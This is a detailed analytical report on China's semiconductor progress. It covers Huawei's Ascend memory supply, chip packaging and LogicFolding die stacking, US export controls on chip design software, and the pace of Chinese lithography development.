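The slower memory doesn't slow prefill, because the arithmetic takes far longer than reading the parameters once. In decode, it makes the chip two and a half times slower. An operator can read prompts on 950PRs and write answers on 950DTs, but the chips then have to pass each conversation's data over the network, and the operator still needs enough 950DTs. Getting enough 950DTs is a growing problem because models that reason at length before answering, or work as agents, produce many more tokens.

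The 950PR is already in mass production, with about 750,000 planned for 2026. According to CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of a broker's research, large-scale deliveries of the 950DT are expected only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 because of limited production capacity, not weak demand. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM could supply about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, which looks optimistic given this delay and CXMT's late start.

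Huawei markets the 950DT's memory as its own product but hasn't named the manufacturer. The specifications suggest that the memory is hard to make. Epoch AI says the chip has places for four stacks, so the 144 GB version needs 36 GB in each, the capacity of a standard 12-layer HBM3E stack. Each stack must also deliver 1 TB a second, compared with 0.8 TB for standard HBM3. CXMT's current HBM3E may fall short if it performs like HBM3. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close the gap with a nonstandard custom design.

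Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will need even more memory. CFi.CN lists it with 288 GB at 9.6 TB a second, exactly what eight 12-layer stacks of standard HBM3E would provide. CXMT can't yet supply that. Huawei has reportedly told some clients that the chip will rely mostly on Korean HBM from unofficial channels. Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling* that Huawei has told some clients to find the memory themselves.

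Stan describes smugglers shipping HBM into China through Hong Kong and using decoy processors. In one such method, described by Wang and colleagues, a firm in another country can mount the stacks in a partly assembled module that the rules still allow it to export, and a Chinese company then removes them and puts them on its own chips. Removing and remounting the stacks probably damages some of them, and stricter enforcement could shrink the supply at any time.

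Huawei is also designing its own HBM. In February 2027 it will present a stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, at a leading chip conference. Faisal notes that the conference accepts only designs that researchers have built and measured, so Huawei probably has working samples. It has not announced a production date.

Huawei's design joins five whole wafers before cutting them into stacks. This allows very dense connections, but the manufacturer cannot leave out dies that failed their tests. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would contain five working dies, even with perfect bonding. At the 35% yield that Wang and colleagues estimate for CXMT's HBM dies, the share would be about 0.5%. To make such a stack in volume, Huawei would need much higher die yields or spare circuits to replace faulty parts.

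## Can packaging and stacking make up for older transistors?

Packaging and stacking can only partly make up for older transistors. A company that can't shrink its transistors can still put more silicon into each chip by placing dies side by side or stacking them. Chinese companies already package dies side by side in large numbers. Huawei released a phone chip with circuits split between two stacked dies in September 2026 and plans an AI chip of this kind for 2030. But every added die must come from a wafer, and Nvidia can use the same methods with transistors that are twice as dense.

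### Placing dies side by side

TSMC calls its version of side-by-side packaging CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The name follows the order of assembly:

1. A fab makes a wafer of silicon interposers, with copper connections running down through the silicon.
2. A machine solders tested processor dies and memory stacks onto the interposers with tiny bumps.
3. The packaging plant fills the gaps with a protective material and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
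4. It solders each module onto a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections out to a spacing the server's main board can use.

One exposure covers about 850 mm² of silicon, so designers who want a larger processor have to join several dies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to increase its largest package from 5.5 times that area (about 4,700 mm²) in 2026 to 14 times (about 12,000 mm², or a square 11 cm wide) in 2028.

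Large packages tend to warp because the substrate shrinks more than the silicon as they cool after soldering. With typical materials, the difference over 11 cm is about a quarter of a millimetre, enough to bend the package and crack some of its connections. The processor also heats the memory beside it, and DRAM loses data faster when hot.

Data also has to enter and leave a die through its edges. Doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so the space for memory connections grows more slowly than the space for computing circuits.

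A package with more parts is more likely to fail, and each failure destroys more good silicon. If each die or stack has a 99% chance of attaching correctly, a package with two processor dies and four memory stacks works 94% of the time, while one with seven dies and eight stacks works 86% of the time. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. At that rate, Huawei would lose two good processor dies and eight scarce HBM stacks for every four Ascend 910Cs it finishes.

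Huawei's plans depend heavily on larger packages. It aims to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's N+4 process should increase transistor density by only about 20%. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, the 970 will need 3.3 times as much processor silicon as the 950, or about seven 400 mm² dies instead of two.

Such a package would make each chip faster without greatly increasing the computing power SMIC gets from each wafer. At the 35% yield used earlier for 400 mm² dies, a wafer gives enough working dies for 25 chips of the 950's size but only seven of the 970's. The wafer's total computing power would rise by 20%, all of it from the denser transistors.

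### How much packaging China can do

SJ Semiconductor is probably the most important Chinese company for packaging AI chips. SMIC and the packaging firm JCET founded it in 2014. Wang links it to Huawei in *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*. According to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026), multi-chip packaging grew from 5.3% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in 2022 to more than 56% by mid-2025, and one customer accounts for over 70% of its sales.

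The company's half-year report for 2026, summarised by 吕, in *盛合晶微第三季度净利润下降46%，近200亿元扩产项目已开工*, gives the stage that each of its methods has reached:

| Method | Stage |
|---|---|
| Dies side by side on a silicon interposer | Large-scale production |
| Dies stacked with solder bumps | Large-scale production |
| Dies side by side on a moulded wiring layer | Small trial runs |
| Dies side by side, joined by small silicon bridges | Process validated |
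| Dies stacked by hybrid bonding | Process validated |

Silicon bridges matter for larger packages because they remove the need for one huge interposer. TSMC uses them in CoWoS-L, which DIGITIMES expected to make up 75% of TSMC's CoWoS production by the end of 2026. SJ Semiconductor can therefore mass-produce the older kind of CoWoS but not yet the main current kind.

Revenue at the chip-packaging company SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) fell by 8% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit fell by 46%. The company blamed a shortage of core materials and the cost of its new equipment. It did not name the materials, but *Q3扣非净利接近“腰斩”！先进封装龙头盛合晶微披露三季报，期内核心物料供给紧张* (黄, 2026) notes that silicon interposers are among the main materials it uses and that it still imports some key materials and machines. Since revenue fell while the company was adding equipment, materials probably limited its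 output more than packaging capacity did.

Other firms are expanding too. JCET, China's largest packaging company, announced a 7.8 billion yuan plant in Shanghai in June, according to Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026). Tongfu, which packages chips for the American designer AMD, plans to raise 4.4 billion yuan, but TrendForce's *China’s OSATs Step Up* (2026) shows that the company will spread the money across memory, car chips and other products. Huatian is further behind. Liao's *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush* describes a 10 billion yuan project to speed up Huatian's move into mass production of side-by-side packages.

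Companies announced nearly ten large packaging projects between May and July 2026, worth about $5.8 billion in total, according to Bork's *China's Investment Boom in Advanced Packaging*. That is less than the $8.1 billion SMIC alone spent on expansion in 2025.

New packaging plants could be ready fairly soon. *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* (Li, 2026) reports that SJ Semiconductor has started building a plant for stacked chips in Shanghai. Even if the plant took 22 months to start production, as in the worked timeline for a new fab, it would start in spring 2028, well before the first stacked Ascend.

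### How hybrid bonding joins two layers of logic

Solder bumps are too large and too far apart for splitting a fast circuit between two dies. Hybrid bonding avoids them:

1. A fab finishes two wafers and covers each with a layer of glass that has small copper pads set into it.
2. Polishing machines make the surfaces almost perfectly flat. A single speck of dust can hold them apart over an area many times its own size.
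3. A bonding machine lines up the wafers face to face and presses them together, and the glass surfaces stick.
4. Heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse.

The copper connections in Huawei's first chip of this kind are 1.5 micrometres apart, or about 440,000 per square millimetre. Solder bumps 40 micrometres apart would allow only 625 in the same area. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) puts the total number of connections at around 50 million, of which 10–15% carry signals.

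Huawei calls its design method LogicFolding. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), a ChinaXiv preprint by He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, describes the method. Engineers divide a circuit between the two layers so that a signal can take a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has more resistance and more charge to move. A 30% shorter wire therefore has about half the delay, which lets the chip run faster or at a lower voltage. Shorter wires also waste less energy.

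### Huawei's results so far

Huawei launched the chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, with a folding phone on 7 September, as TechNode (2026) reported. Huawei called the chip "Kirin 2026" in earlier papers. The table compares it with the Kirin 9030 Pro, using Huawei's own measurements.

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million transistors per mm² of chip footprint | 155 | 238 | +54% |
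| Top processor speed | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz | +13% |
| Power at equal performance: main processor core | – | – | −41% |
| Power at equal performance: graphics | – | – | −58% |
| Power at equal performance: AI circuits | – | – | −66% |

The first version of the paper called the 41% a gain in power efficiency, which would mean only 29% less power. The July version, *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* (He), makes clear that the core uses 41% less power.

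Some of these savings come from a lower voltage rather than directly from stacking. The AI circuits run at 0.55 volts instead of 0.85, and at a 63% lower frequency. Since the energy of each switch is proportional to the square of the voltage, the lower voltage alone would cut that energy by 58%. Huawei probably kept performance the same by using many more circuits at a slower speed. A designer could also do that on a flat chip, but it would take up more space in the phone.

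In its density figure, Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Die photographs in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) show two dies of about 121 mm² each, whereas the previous chip had a single die of 122 mm². Huawei therefore used almost twice as much silicon to get about 50% more transistors. Measured over the area of both dies, density fell from 155 million to 119 million transistors per square millimetre.

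Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro stacks two dies, the upper one made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. About 80,000 vertical connections to the package take up 8% of the lower die's usable area. The lower die holds mostly cache (the processor's fast built-in memory) and input and output circuits, so the chip does not yet have two full layers of logic. But each major block spans both dies, which goes further than putting a separate piece of memory under a processor.

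Huawei's scale is also more generous than the one used for other chipmakers. It gives the Kirin 9030 Pro 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113 million for the same process from their measurements. Converting Huawei's figures in proportion gives a fairer comparison with TSMC:

| | Huawei's figure | Converted figure | TSMC, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
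| 2026, first folded Kirin | 238 | 174 | 5 nm process: 138 |
| 2030 plan | 292 | 214 | N3P: 224 |
| 2031 plan | 400 | 293 | – |

The last converted figure is close to the 295 that TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* attributes to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI thinks folding could let Huawei keep pace with the density of TSMC's single-layer processes until 2030. On the converted scale, Huawei's density by then would still be slightly below that of N3P, which TSMC already offers.

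LogicFolding has still helped Huawei's phone chips. The research firm Bernstein thinks it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to three, IT之家 reports. The American chip designer Qualcomm will reportedly license the patents behind it (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*).

### Why AI chips have to wait until 2030

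Huawei intends to improve the method on three more generations of phone chips before using it in the Ascend 990, around 2030. The 2027 phone chip already exists as test silicon. The Ascend 960, 970 and 980 will all have flat processor dies.

Yield is one reason for the delay. As with Huawei's HBM design, a chipmaker that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies, so the yield of a two-die stack is the square of a single die's yield, the same as for a flat die with twice the area. The table uses the same 0.26 flaws per square centimetre as before and assumes perfect bonding.

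| Die area | One die works | Stack works, dies untested | Stack works, dies tested first | Flaws per cm² at which half of untested stacks work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone chip) | 70% | 49% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% | 35% | 0.09 |
| 800 mm² | 12% | About 1% | 12% | 0.04 |

The fourth column is the number of good stacks per 100 pairs of dies a fab makes. For half of the untested 400 mm² stacks to work, SMIC would need the flaw density that TSMC reached on its first 7 nm process three quarters after mass production began.

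Testing the dies and bonding only good ones would give eight times as many working 800 mm² stacks. But the fab would still throw away 88% of the dies, and testing them doesn't prevent faults that occur during bonding. A folded circuit is also hard to test before bonding, because a signal may start on one layer and finish on the other. Some faults will therefore appear only after bonding, when the manufacturer has to discard the good layer along with the bad one.

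Huawei seems to have made the Kirin 9050 Pro by bonding whole wafers together. The July paper lists wafer-to-wafer bonding among its keywords, and the two dies have exactly the same dimensions, as this method requires. An analyst cited by IT之家 thinks the chip's overall yield may still be low, since Huawei reserves it for its most expensive phones.

The paper by He gives a yield of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy", but this figure must refer to the connections, not the dies. It allows up to 100 faulty vertical connections per million. A chip with 80,000 connections would then have up to eight faults on average, and at eight, nearly every chip without spares would fail. If spare connections fix 99.9% of the faults, about 99% of chips would have no faulty connections left.

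An AI chip is also much harder to cool than a phone processor, which uses perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend uses hundreds. Folding a chip into half its footprint doubles the heat from each square millimetre if power stays the same. With the 41% power saving, the increase would be only 18%, but Huawei would lose that advantage if it used the shorter wires to run the chip faster. Heat from the layer farther from the cooler must also pass through the other layer.

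Adding more layers would make both problems worse. Two complete layers of N+3 could hold at most 310 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's measure, short of the company's target of 400 million for 2031. Three layers of N+3 would be enough, but so would two layers of N+5 if that process turns out as dense as Ahmad and Wagner estimate.

### Why packaging is a weaker chokepoint than lithography

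Most of the tools for hybrid bonding are outside export controls. Epoch AI lists the main ones:

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
| Inspecting bonds and their alignment | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

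Export controls cover the tools that make vertical connections through the silicon, as they do for HBM. Epoch AI expects these controls to hold Huawei back mainly when it tries to improve yields and add a third layer. But the Kirin 9050 Pro already has 80,000 such connections, so its manufacturers evidently have tools that can make them.

B.W. Yang, a Taiwanese professor quoted by TechSoda, disagrees with one row of the table. Yang says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control tools for bonding single dies, and that Huawei chose to bond whole wafers for this reason. Sales figures offer some support for Epoch AI. China's share of revenue at Besi, the Dutch company that leads in these tools, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Besi also sells other machines, though, so the increase may not come from bonding tools.

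Packaging needs far less precision than lithography. Huawei's process tolerates alignment errors of up to 500 nm, over 300 times the 1.5 nm limit on the lithography machines ASML can sell to China. Chinese firms have decades of packaging experience, and several foreign companies sell most of the tools. The step most vulnerable to a supply cutoff is bonding whole wafers, for which Epoch AI names only one supplier, Austria's EV Group. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech now make hybrid bonding tools, and TechSoda says these tools can support connections 1.5 micrometres apart.

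### What Nvidia can do with the same methods

Stacking narrows the gap less because China's competitors use it too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to begin shipping in 2028 with at least two layers from TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If both layers use that process, they will hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as Huawei's single-layer Ascend 970, due the same year. Huawei's target for 2031, on the converted scale, is less than 60% of the Feynman figure.

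Huawei can also link more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks, and a new Huawei system due at the end of 2026 will join up to 8,192. Nvidia's standard system has 72 chips in one rack. By Epoch AI's figures, the 8,192 Ascends have about as much raw computing power as 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, which would fill 17 racks. They also need many more switches and optical links, which use power and floor space and fail more often. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest systems data for distant chips must cross several shared links. Software can reduce the delays by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Linking makes it easier to use many weak chips on one task, but Huawei still has to obtain processor dies and memory for all 8,192 of them.

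## How much does control of chip design software hold a country back?

Control of design software has so far held China back much less than control of lithography machines or memory. American suppliers have been unable to sell freely to Huawei since 2019, yet Huawei has kept designing chips for each new SMIC process. The restrictions could matter more around 2030, when Huawei's old licences may run out and SMIC's processes may need features that older software lacks.

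### From a circuit description to a layout

Engineers write code describing what each circuit in a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software helps them turn that code into a layout of transistors and wires. This takes 12 to 24 months for chips at 7 nm and below, according to *EDA Market Primer* by Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026). About two-thirds of the time goes into checking that the circuit works as intended. The table gives their estimates of suppliers' market shares.

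| Step | What the tools do | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the circuit code on test cases | Synopsys, 45–50%; Cadence, 40–45% |
| Emulation | Run the whole design on special hardware, for 6–12 months if it is a leading AI chip | Cadence, 55–60%; Synopsys, 35–40% |
| Synthesis | Translate the code into small standard circuits | Synopsys, 84–85% |
| Placement and routing | Position these circuits and draw the wires between them | Synopsys and Cadence |
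| Timing check | Calculate whether every signal arrives in time | Synopsys, over 90% |
| Layout check | Compare the layout with the fab's rules and the intended circuit | Siemens, over 85% |

The designer then sends the layout files to the fab, a step called tape-out.

Chip design software needs detailed data about the fab's process, which the fab supplies in a process design kit. The kit contains the layout rules and describes how the transistors behave at different temperatures and voltages. A layout drawn for SMIC's N+3 would break the rules of TSMC's N6, which doesn't allow such closely spaced wires. At 3 nm, a layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 rules. Fabs and software suppliers start work on a new kit about two years before production.

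An error that gets past all the checks can cost $50–100 million for a leading-edge chip and delay it by 6 to 12 months. Designers therefore prefer tools that the fab has approved. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Siemens's checking tool.

Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is the US-based subsidiary of a German company. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) puts their combined share of China's chip design software market at 90% in 2021 and about 80% in 2023. *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (Schnitger Corporation, 2025) cites a figure of over 70% from China's state news agency in April 2025. If these figures are comparable, the share has fallen by about five percentage points a year and at that rate would reach half in 2029. But Chinese suppliers may not have gained all of that business,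 since TrendForce estimated only that they had passed 10% of the market by 2024.

### Correcting the masks

A fab can't simply copy the layout onto a mask. Immersion machines print lines only a fifth as wide as the wavelength of their light, so corners come out rounded and the ends of lines come out short. Mask-correction software, also called optical proximity correction, compensates for this:

1. It simulates how the layout would print.
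2. It compares the result with the intended shapes.
3. It moves the edges on the mask, for example by lengthening a line that would print too short. It may also add thin bars that are too small to print but sharpen the lines beside them.
4. It repeats the simulation until the errors are small enough.

The simulation has to match the fab's own lithography machines and photoresist, so engineers print test patterns, measure them and adjust the simulation. A fab that switches to a Chinese machine or photoresist has to repeat some of this work.

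Multipatterning also requires software to divide one layer among several masks. If three short wires are so close together that no two can share a mask, the designer has to move a wire or the fab has to pay for a third mask. EUV machines would often avoid this problem, so a fab without them depends more on the software.

Chinese companies have been weak in this area. In 2022 TrendForce judged that the manufacturing software of Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, was far behind, according to Design & Reuse's *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design*. Another Chinese firm, Amedac, specialises in such software. A former Synopsys vice-president founded it in 2019, and Synopsys took a 20% stake. SMIC must have adequate correction software from somewhere, because it could not print the finest layers of N+3 without it.

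### What the United States has restricted

The United States first cut off a single customer, Huawei, by adding it to the Entity List in 2019. Synopsys and Cadence could then no longer supply design software to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm.

In August 2022 a broader rule restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that controls the current surrounds it on every side. These transistors are for the most advanced nodes, around 3 nm and below. Reinsch and Junusova report that suppliers responded by removing support for gate-all-around transistors from their software. SMIC's N+3 still uses the older fin-shaped transistors, so the rule hasn't yet affected any chip that China can make at home.

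The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory also covered software for designing packages with several dies, for simulating production processes, and for multipatterning. It applies the same controls to a program and to the keys that unlock it. The United States also added Empyrean to the Entity List that month.

The multipatterning restriction came only a year before SMIC's N+3 chips went on sale, so SMIC's engineers had probably done much of the development before the rule existed.

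### The six-week cut-off of 2025

In May 2025 the United States went much further. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent to three major chip design software companies. Cadence's letter required a licence to supply a broad class of this software to anyone in China. The bureau withdrew the requirement on 2 July, according to a Cadence filing quoted by TipRanks. TrendForce reported that Synopsys told its staff it expected to restore full service within three business days.

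By the end of May, Cadence and Siemens had stopped downloads and updates for Chinese customers, but Synopsys's software was still accessible, according to Caixin Global (2025). Engineers could keep working with the copies they had. The restriction lasted 40 days, which is 5% to 11% of the time it takes to design an advanced chip.

If contracts last three years and end at evenly spread dates, only about 4% of licences would have expired in that time, compared with two-thirds during a two-year ban. The episode therefore gives little evidence of how well Chinese designers would cope with a long ban.

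The threat of losing access to chip design software can affect customers even after a restriction ends. Synopsys (2025) told investors in September that Chinese customers were still hesitating over multi-year contracts after the restriction ended, and were asking whether they could finish a chip if they started one. Synopsys's revenue from ready-made circuit designs fell by 8% from a year earlier, although the company also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of its own decisions.

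Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact* reported that shares in Chinese suppliers rose as investors expected them to benefit. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding a company it had just bought, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year. Its managers said that companies it could not sell to were usually turning to local suppliers. But Kundojjala and colleagues also note that Cadence's business in China grew more than Cadence had forecast that year, so Chinese designers as a group evidently did not abandon American tools once they could buy them again.

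Reinsch and Junusova argue that export controls speed up China's search for substitutes. An association of design-software companies, which want to keep selling to China, helped fund their paper, but Synopsys's experience supports the argument.

There is no sign of a similar ban in 2026. Synopsys (2026) assumed no further changes to export controls in the financial targets it published in August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its November rule on remote access to AI chips mentions no new limits on design software.

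### What Chinese software can do

China has more than 100 developers of chip design software, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026), but most are small. Reinsch and Junusova put these developers' combined research spending at $270 million a year, compared with $4.6 billion worldwide. The developers employ about 4,500 of the world's 43,000 specialists.

Empyrean had revenue of 1.22 billion yuan (about $170 million) in 2024, according to Slkor's *Overview of Chinese EDA Companies* (2025). The three leading suppliers together earned about $16 billion in 2025. Empyrean is strongest in software for analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, whereas AI processors are digital. Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, found that Empyrean had a complete set of tools only for analogue chips and hoped to offer one for leading-edge processors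 by 2030.

Empyrean says its tools support designs down to 7 nm, but it may not have every tool needed to design a 7 nm processor. A 2023 industry report found that Chinese products covered about 70% of the categories of chip design software (EDA) but did not form a complete toolchain.

In November 2026 Empyrean was still buying companies to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, which are central steps in designing a digital chip (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). One of the purchases is a controlling stake in Easy-Logic for about $33 million (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition*). A single design error at the leading edge can cost more than that, so a designer with a choice has little reason to risk an unproven tool just because it is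 cheaper.

Chinese designers can replace foreign software gradually. Kleinhans counts more than 40 steps in the design process, and companies regularly combine tools from several suppliers. Some Chinese products already compete abroad. Primarius, which makes software for modelling transistors, earned about half its 2021 revenue outside China, and S2C sells competitive hardware for testing designs before production. But buying foreign technology has become harder. In 2022 Britain blocked the Chinese startup UniVista from buying Pulsic, a British chip design software company.

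Huawei and local firms have built tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above, and Huawei finished validating them in 2023. But its best chips that year used SMIC's 7 nm process. Huawei must have designed those chips with older American software, newer copies it obtained indirectly, or tools it had not announced.

Stacked chips need new design software because layout tools for flat chips can't assign circuits to layers. The software also has to line up the connections between layers, check the timing of signals that cross between layers and predict how heat will escape. Cao (2026), in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?*, describes two Chinese efforts from May and June 2026. Empyrean introduced Argus, which checks the layouts of stacked chips. Researchers at Peking University showed a prototype design tool that they said would work with LogicFolding,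 Huawei's method of splitting circuits between two layers.

Huawei must already have had working software of its own. It began selling its first folded chip in September 2026. If design took at least a year and production took five months, its engineers must have started by spring 2025, about a year before either announcement. Huawei's private tools are therefore probably more advanced than those Chinese suppliers offer publicly, at least for this kind of chip.

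### How long old copies remain useful

Software is in some ways a poor target for export controls. It is easy to copy and does not wear out, unlike a lithography machine, which can also print only a limited number of wafers. Restricted software also gets past the controls. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Cadence admitted to 56 export violations between 2015 and 2020, in which it sold $45 million worth of design tools and technology to a Chinese military university that was using another name.

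Huawei is the best evidence that old design software can stay useful for years. Reinsch and Junusova report that the company bought many ten-year licences that support designs down to 7 nm. Seven years after the United States cut it off from its suppliers, Huawei is still releasing new phone and AI chips. But some of its software may be newer than 2019, so its success doesn't prove that the old copies were enough.

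Most modern licences offer less protection because they expire. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that suppliers moved from permanent to time-limited licences between about 2005 and 2015. The fee now includes updates, but a customer who stops paying loses access to the software. If Huawei bought its ten-year licences shortly before May 2019, they will expire by 2029. Its engineers could try to bypass the licence locks, but they would still have no supplier to fix bugs or add features.

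The features missing from old design software will matter more as SMIC's processes change. Software suppliers added routing tools for multipatterning at 7 nm and are adding support for power wires on the back of the wafer at 2 nm. SMIC could need such wires for N+5, two generations after its current process, and a program from 2019 can't handle them unless someone extends it.

Getting process data is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2022. Kleinhans expected the October 2022 controls to hold Chinese fabs at 14 nm. Chinese software firms would have needed data from TSMC or Samsung for anything finer, and the United States could easily have blocked their access. SMIC has since reached 7 nm and beyond, so it can give its data to Huawei and Empyrean. Chinese software firms still lack data for TSMC's newest processes, but Chinese designers can't freely order advanced AI chips from TSMC anyway.

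Replacing the whole set of tools would still take years. Kleinhans thought a complete Chinese rival to the big three was unlikely before 2030, and experts cited by Reinsch and Junusova expect leading-edge Chinese tools to take at least another decade. China can keep designing chips with less capable tools than these, because they only have to keep up with SMIC's manufacturing.

The history of Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, shows how hard it is to write chip design software from scratch. Mentor was the largest supplier in the late 1980s when it decided to rewrite all its software. The new version arrived in 1992, years late, slow and full of bugs, and Cadence overtook Mentor. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that no startup could build a full set of tools from scratch. But Mentor's customers could switch to Cadence, whereas Chinese designers under a lasting ban would have to put up with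 poor Chinese tools and help fix them.

A ban on chip design software would probably hurt smaller AI chip designers more than Huawei. Their licences would run out within a few years, and few of them could afford to write their own software.

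## What could make the catch-up faster or slower than past cases?

China will probably build working lithography prototypes faster than ASML did, but it may need just as long to turn them into machines that chipmakers can rely on. Published research, hired engineers and state money help most with the prototypes. Reliable machines also require experienced component suppliers and fabs willing to run unfinished equipment, and China is short of both.

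The history of EUV fits this pattern so far. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines seven years after it joined the commercial development of EUV. China's serious effort produced the Shenzhen prototype after about four years. The comparison overstates China's speed, because the Shenzhen team used parts from ASML's machines, and China was no faster if the effort really began with the government's 2015 plan. After shipping its demonstration machines, ASML took another 13 years to reach commercial production.

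### What China gains by coming second

ASML had to choose between competing designs and materials. For example, it tried liquid xenon in its EUV light source before it turned to tin, a detour that AI Futures Project says China can skip. But the Shenzhen prototype already uses tin, so its 2025 date reflects the time saved. Subtracting that time from the remaining years as well would count it twice.

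Knowing that a design works may also help less than it seems, since SMEE failed to build a dry 193 nm machine even though ASML was already selling them when SMEE started.

Hiring experienced engineers could speed up the catch-up. The seven experts in CSET's 2021 survey rated skilled people as the most important input China lacked for making chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. The sample is small, but SMIC's history supports their view. AI Futures Project attributes SMIC's rise to a global player to Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers who followed. Huawei is now recruiting from TSMC, ASML and the American toolmakers Applied Materials and KLA, according to Nikkei Asia.

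One engineer knows only a small part of an EUV machine. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work. China therefore needs experienced people from many fields, including those Zeiss and Trumpf work in. The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) that former ASML engineers help most with making the parts work together. They know how much error each part can contribute before the whole machine fails, and how to correct the machine as it warms up and drifts. Triolo also reports that Huawei poaches engineers from other Chinese chip companies, which helps Huawei but adds no skilled people to the country.

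**Stolen designs.** Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, according to AI Futures Project, and a former employee took secrets to China. ASML said the employee's theft was probably not material to its business. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, cites a Dutch newspaper report that a former ASML employee who stole secrets now works for Huawei.

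Nobody outside these companies knows how much time the thefts saved. A stolen drawing can show the shape of a mirror without showing how to polish it. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China’s Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) argues that the real barrier is ASML's supply chain and three decades of production-line data.

Chinese toolmakers get some production data without stealing from ASML. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the settings they use on leading foreign machines, so that local suppliers can tune their own machines. This is probably very useful for etching and deposition, where a fab can run the foreign and Chinese machines on the same wafers. It can't help with EUV, because no Chinese fab has a foreign EUV machine.

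**Foreign parts.** Imported components let engineers work on a complete machine before Chinese suppliers can make every part. In KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, the former CIA analyst Alex Rubin compares this to China's C919 airliner, which has American and European parts. But ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

### How much state money can do

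China's main chip investment fund, the Big Fund, began its third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). Lithography is one of its stated targets. The government expects the fund to attract another 1.38 trillion yuan of private investment.

The fund is large for toolmakers but modest for the whole industry. TrendForce reports Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024. At that rate, the fund's $48 billion would cover 15 months of purchases. Triolo says officials have also been slow to pay out the money because of earlier corruption scandals. A newer state venture fund aims to raise up to a trillion yuan and can wait 15 to 20 years for a return, which suits lithography better.

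China's earlier spending shows that money doesn't guarantee fast progress. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS cite an estimate that China has put $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%. The table compares lithography targets from a 2015 government roadmap, as listed by Allen, with what has happened since.

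| Target | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines made in China | Before 2020 | SMEE sold almost none |
| Chinese immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 | On trial at SMIC from September 2025 |
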